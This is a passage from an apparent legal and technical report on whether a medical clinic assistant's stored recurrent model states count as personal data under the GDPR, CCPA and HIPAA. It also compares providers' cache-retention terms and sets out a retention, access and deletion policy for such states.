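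The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's national regulators, splits the definition of personal data into two questions in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026): does the information relate to a person, and if so, can someone identify that person? The guidelines are still a draft. Public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to the Berlin regulator (Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, 2026). The law firm Sidley says in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the final version will replace guidance from 2014.

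Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect, and a saved state arguably does so in all three ways. Its content comes from what the patient typed, and Fu and colleagues showed that a probe can read some of it. The clinic keeps the state to answer this patient using the earlier conversation. The state also affects the replies, as the swaps between conversations showed. Under the EDPB's draft, relating to a person through effect requires a concrete possibility that the person will be treated differently as a result. An assistant that keeps suggesting taxis would meet that condition even if nobody could decode any of the state.

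A state that the clinic stores can be personal data even if people can't read it. The European Data Protection Board wrote in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which concerns AI models, that information can relate to a person even in a form that only machines can read.

The second question is about identification, which in the draft means distinguishing someone from others so that they can be treated differently. A reference code can do this without a name, and so can a combination of attributes that only one person in the group has. For data to be anonymous, the risk of identification must be insignificant, but it doesn't have to be zero. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU said the risk can be insignificant because the law prohibits identification or because identification would take a disproportionate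 amount of time, cost and labour.

The draft takes a broad view of what people might do, including complex analyses as well as techniques the holder could hire someone else to carry out. It warns against relying on a holder's lack of motivation and doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. A clinic that uses an open-weight model would therefore struggle to argue that its states are too difficult to read, because anyone can download the model and train a probe.

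Still, learning a fact from a state does not necessarily reveal whose state it is. Picking one patient out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits of information. The best probe result described earlier supplied roughly 1.2 bits about which of four conditions a patient had. An attacker would need about eleven independent facts of that quality, so the published probes alone would rarely single anyone out. A rare disease would supply much more information, and a name that the patient typed could be enough to identify them if the attacker can test a list of names against the state.

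### A state stored beside an account number

The clinic's own copy of the state is clearly personal data, whether or not its staff can read the numbers. The clinic has already identified the patient, because it files the state under the patient's account to load the right one in the morning.

The state probably also counts as health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing except under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or the provision of care. The EDPB's opinion quotes a 2023 Court of Justice ruling against Meta, which held that when sensitive and ordinary data are collected together and can't be separated, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. That ruling was about the moment of collection, when the patient's messages are still separate. But a recurrent state fits its description well, because the diagnosis and the parking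 question share the same numbers, so the clinic can't classify part of the state as medical and the rest as routine.

### A contractor without the key

Suppose the clinic replaces the account numbers with random codes, keeps the list that links codes to patients, and stores the states with a contractor. The 2025 judgment dealt with a similar arrangement. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which winds down failing EU banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code, and only the SRB could link the codes to names. Commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

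The Court rejected the argument that coded data are personal data for everyone simply because somebody holds the key. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which held the key, but might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding or identify the writers by other means, such as cross-checking. The SRB had to name Deloitte as a recipient either way, because the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets it in the same way as the GDPR.

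The clinic must therefore mention the contractor in its privacy notice, whatever the contractor can or can't identify.

It is less settled whether the contractor holds personal data. The EDPB's draft says that if data is personal for a controller, it is also personal for a company that processes it on the controller's behalf. In its example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis, and the records are personal data for both. On that view, a hosting company that stores the clinic's states has a processor's legal duties even if it never sees a name. The Board reasons that controllers could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing. The judgment doesn't state this rule, though, and Deloitte was also working at the SRB's request, as an independent valuer. A hosting company could cite the judgment in its own defence, but that would be risky because the regulators who would investigate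 it wrote the draft.

The position changes if the recipient decides for itself what to do with the data, as in the draft's example of a hospital that sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute. Whether the data is personal then depends on the institute's own ability to identify people. If the clinic gave coded states to a university laboratory, the laboratory would have to consider what other data it could compare them with. Passing the states on can also change the answer, because the Court treats data as personal for the transfer and for the next recipient's later use if that recipient may be able to identify the patients.

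The draft lists cybercriminals and rogue employees among the people whose abilities may matter when deciding whether data is personal. In one example, a media company shares coded data but keeps the key on servers with outdated security. Outsiders who intercepted the data could probably also break into those servers, so the data would not be anonymous for them. A clinic would have the same problem if it kept its code list on the same poorly protected network as the stored states.

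### After the transcript is gone

If a clinic deletes a patient's conversation but keeps the state filed under the patient's account, the deletion doesn't change the state's legal status. The clinic has deleted only the readable copy, and the state still shapes the assistant's replies.

If the clinic also removes the account number and destroys the code list, it has a better argument that the stored state is not personal data. Nobody appears to have published a recovery of long text from a released model's recurrent state alone, and the probes would rarely pick out one patient. But anyone who has the conversation from another source, such as the patient's phone, a mail server or an old backup, can run it through the model and compare the result with the stored state, and a close match would show whose state it is. The state therefore works like a fingerprint of the conversation, and the draft's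 example treats browser fingerprints as identifying people.

Whether a stored state counts as personal data can also change as attack methods improve, and the EDPB recommends periodically reassessing data that once seemed anonymous. Most of the security research on recurrent states is less than a year old, so an assessment from early 2026 would already be out of date.

Some states contain nothing personal. The checkpoint taken after the clinic's standard instructions, before any patient has typed anything, is an obvious example.

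### Trained models and session states

The EDPB's 2024 opinion is the closest to official guidance on information stored as numbers in a model. The Irish regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The Board answered that such a model is not always anonymous, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters, and that regulators should check each model. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of directly extracting personal data about people in the training data and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant.

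The opinion covers only models trained on personal data, so it does not directly apply to a state that the model computes while answering a patient. The EDPB's other AI guidance from July 2026, the *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), is also about training data.

The Board's reasoning may fit states less well than it fits model weights. Developers publish weights or keep them for years, and outsiders may have unlimited time to attack them. A state may exist for a fraction of a second on a machine that few people can reach. The Board accepts that a model available only to employees may need less testing than a public one. Many of the safeguards it lists, such as careful selection of training sources, have no counterpart in a chat.

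On balance, though, the opinion's reasoning fits stored states better than weights. Weights mix data from a vast number of people, and the opinion notes that models usually contain no separate records to isolate. A session file is a separate record, from one conversation and usually one person. The opinion also says that a model designed to supply personal data about particular people, such as one fine-tuned to imitate someone's voice, can't be anonymous. A session state is similarly designed to carry one patient's information into later replies.

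The attacks that regulators should look for, which include inferring attributes, reconstructing inputs and extracting data through queries, also have close equivalents in the earlier sections. The Board warns that a successful defence against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks, and this applies equally to the equivalents described earlier.

The Board considers that the GDPR covers personal data that the controller collects while using a model, even if the model itself is anonymous. The patient's message is personal data when it arrives, and turning it into a state counts as processing it. The clinic therefore needs a legal basis for creating the state, whether or not the resulting numbers are personal data.

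### A copy of the text or a technical by-product

Some lawyers will want to treat the state as a copy of the conversation, and some engineers as temporary working data. There is evidence for both views. Probes find private facts in the states of released models, but the hybrids that Afendulev and colleagues tested almost never returned an exact item from the state alone and sometimes treated words that had never appeared as if they had.

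A stored state doesn't have to contain a legible or complete copy of the text to be personal data under the GDPR. The EDPB's opinion includes inaccurate personal data inferred statistically, so a state that wrongly suggests a patient has epilepsy could qualify, and it could be worse for the patient than an accurate one.

The GDPR also contains no general exemption for temporary data. EU copyright law does exempt certain transient copies that form part of a technical process, which suggests that lawmakers write such a rule when they want one. The GDPR's duties do matter less in practice when data is short-lived. A private working copy that is overwritten at the next token raises hardly any question of retention or access. The technical reading therefore makes good sense for copies in a GPU's working memory, but much less for a checkpoint that a service keeps overnight to resume a named patient's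 conversation.

### What became of the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission tried to narrow the definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as a set of amendments to the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act, intended to cut businesses' compliance costs. Under the Commission's text, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person with the means it was reasonably likely to use. It would also not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

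The first part largely follows the 2025 judgment. The second part goes further than the judgment, because the Court had said that when a sender makes data available to someone who can identify the person, the data become indirectly personal for the sender too. The change would have helped a laboratory that shares coded states but made no difference to the clinic, which holds the account numbers.

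The member states did not accept the proposed change to the definition of personal data. The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) report that the position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation (replacing identifying details with codes). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the position would also make more personal data available for AI training, which could matter to a company that wants to train on its users' saved sessions.

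None of this is law yet, so in December 2026 the clinic has to apply the existing definition. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, and a 17 November article listed on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page treats the package as a proposal.

### What the clinic would have to do

If the state is personal data, the clinic may use it only for the purpose it gave when it collected the data, or a compatible one. Resuming the conversation is within that purpose. Training a probe on old states to estimate patients' ages, or to find out who might have epilepsy, is a new purpose that would need its own justification, and it would also create new health data.

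The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. The clinic may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires, and it has to apply that test to each checkpoint separately. The latest checkpoint is enough to resume the chat. An earlier one may be necessary for replay, the only method that removed a statement exactly. Being able to delete a statement can be a legitimate reason to keep a few checkpoints, even though the clinic would then hold more personal data, but it doesn't justify keeping every checkpoint the software saves.

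The duty to give access is especially hard to apply to a stored state. Article 15 of the GDPR gives the patient a right to a copy of their data, and in a 2023 case involving the credit agency CRIF, the Court of Justice held that the copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction. A 75 MiB file of numbers from Qwen3.8-27B is faithful, but the patient couldn't understand it. They could read the transcript, but it doesn't show which parts the state still holds. If asked to describe its own state, the model could report things that were never in the conversation, and a probe would produce new guesses about the patient's health, some of them wrong.

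The most useful answer is probably the transcript, with a note that the service also keeps a state computed from it. The note should explain what the state is for, how long it lasts and who receives it. The clinic could offer the raw file on request, after checking that it contains nothing about other people. If the clinic has deleted the transcript, it can no longer give an intelligible answer about data it still uses, so there is good reason to delete the transcript and the state together. A contractor that can't tell whose state it holds is in a different position. The Court noted that an organisation can't be bound by duties that depend on identifying someone if it has no way to identify them.

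Under Article 17, the patient can demand erasure in certain cases, for example when they withdraw consent and the clinic has no other legal basis, or when the clinic no longer needs the data. Exceptions include legal duties to keep records and the defence of legal claims. A clinic may well have to keep the medical record for years, but that duty would rarely cover the assistant's state. If a diagnosis turns out to be wrong, the patient can also demand correction under Article 16.

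The GDPR doesn't define what erasure from a block of numbers involves. Deleting the whole state clearly satisfies it, but telling the model to forget does not, since most of Ramesh's secret codes still came back. It is less clear whether masking combined with subtraction is enough, because the scoring attack barely worked afterwards but much of the difference in the state remained. An operator's argument that the remaining risk is insignificant would be weak when replay takes a few seconds, and one failed attack can't show that others would fail.

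When the clinic corrects or erases the data, Article 19 also requires it to tell everyone to whom it disclosed them, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. That includes the taxi company in the earlier example if the booking mentioned epilepsy. The taxi company then has to decide what its own duties are.

Article 32 requires security that matches the risk, and lists encryption as one possible measure. If someone steals the stored states, the clinic normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator under Article 33, unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A clinic that had classified its stored states as technical data might not realise that it had to report the theft.

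### California and US health privacy law

California passed AB 1008 in 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. It amended the California Consumer Privacy Act so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

A recurrent state resembles both examples. It is a lossy compression of a conversation, and it can output text, but only when someone loads it into the model. The list isn't exhaustive, so a court would not have to decide which example fits. The amendment removes the argument that a state's format keeps it from being personal information, but the information must still be reasonably linkable to a consumer or household. The Act applies mainly to larger for-profit businesses and largely exempts health information that medical privacy laws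 already cover, so it is more likely to matter to a general chat service than to a clinic.

An American clinic would look first to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. HIPAA protects identifiable health information in any form or medium, so it would be hard to argue that a stored state is exempt because it consists of numbers. HIPAA is also stricter about contractors than the 2025 European judgment. The US health department said in its 2016 guidance on cloud computing that a company storing only encrypted patient data is bound by HIPAA even if it doesn't have the key.

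De-identified data falls outside these rules. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical. Under HIPAA, the clinic can de-identify data in two ways. It can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and record numbers. This works on a table of patients, but a state has no field for the name, so the clinic would have to remove the identifiers from the text and compute a new state from what is left. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small, but so little research on recurrent states has been published that the expert may have little basis for this judgment.

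HIPAA gives patients the right to see records that the clinic uses to make decisions about them, and to request changes to those records. A stored state might count as such a record if the assistant uses it to decide how urgently to book an appointment, but might not if the assistant uses it only to answer questions about parking. HIPAA has no general right to erasure, so an American patient who wanted the diagnosis removed would usually have to rely on the clinic's policy or on state law.

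### Court orders to preserve data

A court can also stop a service from deleting data. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The order came in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The general obligation to keep new logs ended that September, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved.

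The order concerned logs of the model's output, which wouldn't ordinarily include cached states, but a differently worded order could cover them. The US rules on evidence in civil cases cover data in any medium from which someone can obtain information, directly or after translating it into a usable form. Short-lived data aren't automatically exempt. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California required a file-sharing site to preserve server data that existed only in working memory, but stressed that its decision depended on the facts of the case.

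Storage cost would be a strong objection to saving states. A service with a million sessions a day would add about 72 TiB of data daily if it saved one 75 MiB checkpoint per session, whereas the transcripts would take perhaps 12 gigabytes. A party with the transcripts would also gain little from the states, since anyone with the same model can recompute the states from them, apart from small rounding differences. US courts generally penalize the loss of data only when it cannot be restored or replaced.

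The objection is much weaker if the service has deleted the transcripts and kept the states. The states might then be the only remaining evidence of what a user told the assistant, and the other side in a lawsuit could ask for them along with the model needed to read them. A service that regards its states as disposable would be safer deleting them on a regular schedule before any dispute arises, because once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, deleting relevant data may break the rules.

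## Rules for keeping, sharing and deleting stored states

To delete its states on a regular schedule, the clinic has to decide how long to keep each copy, who may use it, and how staff will check that it has been deleted. If the clinic uses a model through a large provider, the provider has already made some of these decisions.

### What providers keep

Large providers store internal values from customers' prompts for reuse, and their terms for developers usually limit storage to about a day. OpenAI may keep encrypted key and value tensors (arrays of numbers) on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours. Anthropic keeps such values only in memory, according to its *Prompt caching*. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a cache that moves from memory to encrypted storage when memory is full. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* describes a similar cache for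 OpenAI's models on Azure.

| Service | Where the values are | When the service deletes them | Can the customer prevent storage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | GPU machines, encrypted | Within 24 hours | Yes, with a setting in each request |
| Anthropic | Memory only | "Promptly" after at least 5 minutes or 1 hour without use | Usually, by not requesting caching |
| Google, Gemini models | Memory, then encrypted storage | Within 24 hours | Yes, for storage alone or for both |
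| Microsoft, newer OpenAI models | Memory, then storage on the GPU machines | Within 24 hours | No |

Some advertised lifetimes are minimums. OpenAI's customers can choose 30 minutes or 12 hours, but OpenAI may keep the values for longer, and the only upper limit is 24 hours. At Anthropic, the lifetime starts again with each reuse, and AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* describes the same rule for Amazon's Bedrock service. The start of a patient's conversation can therefore stay in a "five-minute" cache for hours if the patient keeps chatting.

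Providers may still keep some data under zero data retention, an arrangement for some business customers. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to retain prompts or responses after processing a request, but it also lists the encrypted tensors among the data it may store for up to 24 hours under this arrangement. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines the term as storing no prompts or responses at rest, which still allows a cache in memory. Google Cloud tells customers who can't have data stored at rest to turn off its storage tier, which is on by default for supported models. Its earlier page, *Vertex AI and zero data retention*, described caching in memory only. A clinic that approved the service on those earlier terms could now have patient data in storage without having changed a setting.

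OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many AI providers, asks in its blog post *Is implicit caching prompt retention* whether automatic caching should count as retention. It says caching at the customer's explicit request never does. This distinction depends on who asked for the cache, but the cache contains the same information about the patient in both cases.

Under ordinary terms, providers often keep the readable text much longer than the internal values. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for some models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and may keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. Amazon Bedrock customers can choose a setting that blocks any model requiring retention, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS applies this setting separately in each region, so a clinic that uses a second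 region has to set it again there.

Deleting a chat is also separate from clearing the cache. Conversations stored through OpenAI's developer service remain until the customer deletes them, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets customers clear the prompt cache by hand. After deleting a chat, the clinic should assume that cached values remain until they expire, although new prompts without the diagnosis won't match them.

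These terms describe key-value caches and do not mention recurrent states. If a provider served a hybrid model, a 24-hour limit on key and value tensors might not cover the recurrent state or the convolution history. Google's terms for its memory cache are broader because they include "derived data". The clinic's contract should go further and cover anything computed from a patient's messages that the service could use in a later request.

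### A service that keeps nothing

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service that runs AI tasks too large for Apple's devices. Its servers may use personal data only to answer the user's request, and must not retain it after the response, even in logs or for debugging. Nobody but the user may access the data, not even Apple's staff. Each server creates new random encryption keys for its data storage when it restarts and doesn't save the old ones, so any data left there becomes unreadable. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the service to Google Cloud with Google and NVIDIA, so the design does not depend on Apple owning the data centre.

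A server that keeps nothing can't resume an earlier chat from a saved state, so the user's device or the clinic has to store the text and send it again. For the clinic, the benefits outweigh the extra work. A 3,000-token conversation takes up about 12 kilobytes as text, and the model could reread it in about four seconds at the speed Ramesh measured for Kimi Linear. The clinic would then have one readable record to protect and correct instead of many copies of a state.

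During an active chat, though, a server that kept nothing would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every message. Fu and colleagues propose a less strict rule of clearing or recomputing recurrent states at session boundaries. The clinic can combine the two ideas by reusing the state during a chat and rebuilding it from the text when the patient returns.

### Treating the state like the text

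Fu and colleagues recommend that serving systems give a recurrent state the same access control and isolation as the prompt that produced it. Słowikowski and Majewski recommend treating a model's last-layer token vectors as equal in sensitivity to the original text. Their evidence, from short prompts in GPT-2 Small, supports the rule for token vectors but is weak support for applying it to recurrent states. The direct evidence about recurrent states comes from the probes.

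Under this rule, anyone who is not allowed to read the patient's conversation is not allowed to open the saved session either. Clinics can easily overlook engineers who have no access to medical records but can read cache folders. A memory dump that a clinic sends to a software supplier after a crash may also contain patients' states.

A stored state should keep the sensitivity classification of the text that produced it, even after someone edits or deletes that text. The classification should not drop automatically after a certain number of messages, because facts don't fade from the state at a steady rate.

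### One user and a fixed deadline

Providers usually separate caches by organisation, project or workspace, so two patients of the same clinic can share a cache. OpenAI lets a customer set a different cache key for each user and says this helps prevent people from probing the cache for other users' text.

On its own server, the clinic can encrypt each session with a separate key. Authenticated encryption, which also detects changes to a file, can tie the file to the patient's account, the model version and an expiry time. If any of these doesn't match, the software does not open the file. This would prevent it from loading another patient's state by mistake. The only exception is the checkpoint taken after the clinic's standard instructions, which all patients can share.

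Each state needs two time limits. The first deletes the state after a period without use, such as an hour. The second sets a maximum age, such as 12 hours, so that regular use can't keep the state in storage indefinitely.

### Recording copies and transfers

The clinic can't delete copies it doesn't know about, so it should log every time a state leaves the system that created it. This includes moving a state to an external store, backing it up, sending it to a contractor or loading it into another model. In its catalogue of security controls, NIST, the US standards agency, asks for similar audit records that show what happened, when and where, and who was responsible. The clinic's log should also record the state's expiry time and which parts moved, because the recurrent state and the KV cache may go to different places.

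Logging every copy within a GPU would produce too many records to be useful. For routine transfers between machines in the same service, a list of the machines involved is probably enough.

The deletion log must not repeat the private text that was deleted. An entry such as "deleted epilepsy from session 418" preserves the diagnosis the patient wanted removed. Replacing "epilepsy" with a hash, a short code computed from the word, doesn't solve the problem, because anyone can compute the hashes of a list of diagnoses and look for a match. The entry should instead identify the message by a random number.

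Hashes of whole prompts are harder to match because the attacker must guess the full text, but customers should still ask how a provider handles them. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching*, which covers Claude models on Google's platform, excludes hashes from some extra protections for customer data.

### Checking deletion against a stated standard

The rules should define "deleted" in a way that someone can test. NIST's guide to media sanitization, SP 800-88, distinguishes three levels for storage devices. Clearing protects against simple recovery tools, purging protects against laboratory methods, and destruction also makes the device unusable. The organisation chooses a level based on how sensitive the data is and what will happen to the device, then checks and records the result.

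The guide deals mainly with whole devices, but the clinic can't wipe a shared disk to remove one session. It can instead destroy the session's encryption key, which the guide calls cryptographic erase. Linera uses the same method for an agent's notes. If each session has its own key, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in backups. This fails if the software ever wrote an unencrypted copy to disk, or if a backup also contains the key. It also doesn't affect decrypted values in GPU memory, so the server has to overwrite those.

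Removing one statement from a stored state needs a different standard. The strictest, which Ramesh used, is that the result matches the state the model would have had if it had never stored the statement. Replay is the only method shown to meet this standard. An operator that uses a faster method should report what it tested, such as whether the model still gives the deleted answer or whether a particular scoring attack finds any trace of it.

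The clinic can test its deletion procedure on an invented patient. Staff would give the assistant a distinctive fact, let it use the fact in a summary and a plan, and then withdraw the fact. They could then search the notes, run the scoring attack and compare the rebuilt state with one from a conversation that never contained the fact. They should repeat the test after every update to the serving software, since an update can add a cache that the procedure misses.

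### Restricting shared power readings

Fu and colleagues propose that GPU operators treat whole-device power readings as customer data when several customers share a device. They found that a program inside one customer's partition could also read the signal, so keeping customers out of the host system isn't enough.

Such a restriction has precedents. Linux limited access to processor power readings after researchers used them to recover encryption keys. After the Energon study, NVIDIA recommended turning off such measurements on partitioned GPUs and in confidential computing. Fu and colleagues also cite an attack that identified a neighbour's language model from readings of data transfers, so the rule should cover more than power readings.

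The operator can still collect the readings for its own use. A clinic that rents part of a GPU usually can't change this setting, so it should either find out from the host who can see the readings or rent the whole device.

### Objections

These rules require some recomputation, but clearing states overnight need not be expensive. For OpenAI models with the usual discount, storing part of a prompt for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the normal processing price, and reusing it costs 0.1 times that price. Suppose a patient's messages use the same opening text ten times in the evening and ten times the next morning. The table gives the total cost as a multiple of the price of processing that text once without caching.

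| Policy | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clear overnight, rebuild in the morning | 2 × (1.25 + 9 × 0.1) | 4.3 |
| Pay for a 12-hour lifetime | 2.5 + 19 × 0.1 | 4.4 |
| Never reuse anything | 20 × 1 | 20 |

Clearing overnight costs slightly less than the longer lifetime, while not caching at all costs more than four times as much. These are one provider's prices, so the clinic's costs would differ. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers load the cache before the first question. The clinic could similarly rebuild the state when the patient signs in, which would hide most of the four-second wait. Rebuilding would take several minutes for an agent with 200,000 tokens of history, so its operator has more reason to keep the state longer.

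Protecting the state like text is reasonable even though nobody has published a recovery of long text from a recurrent state alone. A correct guess about the diagnosis is enough to harm the patient, and a hybrid model's saved session also includes the more readable KV cache. The clinic already needs access controls and encryption for the transcript, so applying them to the state adds little work.

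Some operators may also argue that states don't last long enough to need rules. A short lifetime does help. The number of states in storage at any moment is

$$N = \lambda T$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which the service creates states and $T$ is how long each one lasts. A service with a million new sessions a day would hold a million states if each lasted 24 hours, about 42,000 if each lasted an hour, and about 3,500 if each lasted five minutes. Someone who copied the store once would get far less from the last of these. But an insider who copied every new state for a day would still get a million of them, so short lifetimes don't replace access control.

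### Keeping enough to delete exactly

Replay seems to require the clinic to keep more data, because it uses both the rest of the conversation and a checkpoint from before the statement. Data minimisation, the principle of keeping no more than the purpose requires, suggests keeping neither.

The conflict is smaller than it looks because the old checkpoint is optional. The clinic can start from the shared checkpoint after its standard instructions and process the whole edited conversation. Patients' checkpoints only save time. Suppose a session has $n$ tokens, the software saves a checkpoint every $k$ tokens, and the patient is equally likely to withdraw a statement from any point. Replay then covers an average of about

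$$\frac{n}{2} + \frac{k}{2}$$

tokens, compared with $n$ when there are no checkpoints. Even very frequent checkpoints therefore save only about half the work. For the clinic's 3,000-token chat, this is at most two seconds, which hardly justifies storing extra copies of health data. For a 200,000-token agent session at the same speed, checkpoints every 20,000 tokens would cut the average from 4.4 minutes to 2.4. The saving is greater if people mostly withdraw things they have just said, but then one or two recent checkpoints are enough.

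The remaining text should last at least as long as any state made from it, because replay can't work without the text. A patient may want the text deleted while the assistant still remembers the conversation. The clinic should explain that it could then remove a later mistake only by deleting the whole session.

As a compromise for conversations that last weeks, the assistant could end each day by writing a short summary of what it needs next time, such as "appointment on Tuesday at 10, needs parking". The patient could correct the summary, and the clinic could then delete the day's text and state. The next session would start from the summary alone, so withdrawing a fact would mean editing a few lines and rebuilding the state from them. The assistant would lose some detail. The patient should see the whole summary, because even a note such as "book a taxi" could hint at the diagnosis.

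### Rules for the clinic's assistant

The table applies these rules to a clinic that runs a hybrid model on a rented server. The lifetimes are examples for short conversations about appointments, and a legal duty to keep records could require longer lifetimes. Each conversation has its own encryption key, which the clinic stores separately from its backups.

| Copy | Lifetime | Who may read it | If the patient withdraws a statement | How the clinic checks |
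|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | Until the appointment is over, at most 30 days | The patient and staff involved in their care | Remove the statement and later passages the patient selects, then encrypt the new version with a new key | A staff member reads the new version |
| Checkpoint after the standard instructions | Until the instructions change | The serving software, for all patients | Keep it | Rebuild it from the instructions and compare |
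| Working copies in GPU memory | One hour after the last message, at most 12 hours | The serving software | Stop using them and overwrite them | Read the blocks in a test session and look for zeros |
| Saved session, with the recurrent state, convolution history, KV cache and token IDs | The same | The serving software, for this patient only | Destroy the old key and rebuild from the edited text | Try to open the old file, and compare the new state with a second rebuild |
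| Earlier checkpoints of the session | Not kept for short chats | Nobody | Destroy any that exist | Search the checkpoint index and the transfer log |
| Summaries, notes and plans | No longer than the text they came from | The patient and staff involved in their care | Delete them and write new ones from the edited text | Search for the fact and compare the assistant's choices with those in a test session without it |
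| Backups of text and notes, but not states | 30 days | Backup staff, without the keys | Destroy the key to the old version | Restore a sample and confirm that the old version won't open |
| Emails and bookings sent to others | Set by the recipient | The recipient | Ask the recipient to correct or delete the information | Record the reply |
| Transfer and deletion log | One year | The privacy officer | Add an entry without the withdrawn words | Check a sample for patient text |

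Suppose the patient mentions epilepsy at 6 p.m. and leaves at 6:20. The server deletes the state at 7:20, and the overnight backup includes only the encrypted text and notes. When the patient signs in at 9 a.m., the server rebuilds the state from the text. At 9:20 the patient explains that the diagnosis was wrong.

The assistant shows the patient the original statement, its advice about driving and the plan to book a taxi, and the patient selects all three for removal. The software saves the edited text under a new key, destroys the old key and rebuilds the state in about four seconds. Destroying the old key also makes the old text in the overnight backup unreadable. If the assistant has already booked the taxi, a staff member has to cancel it.
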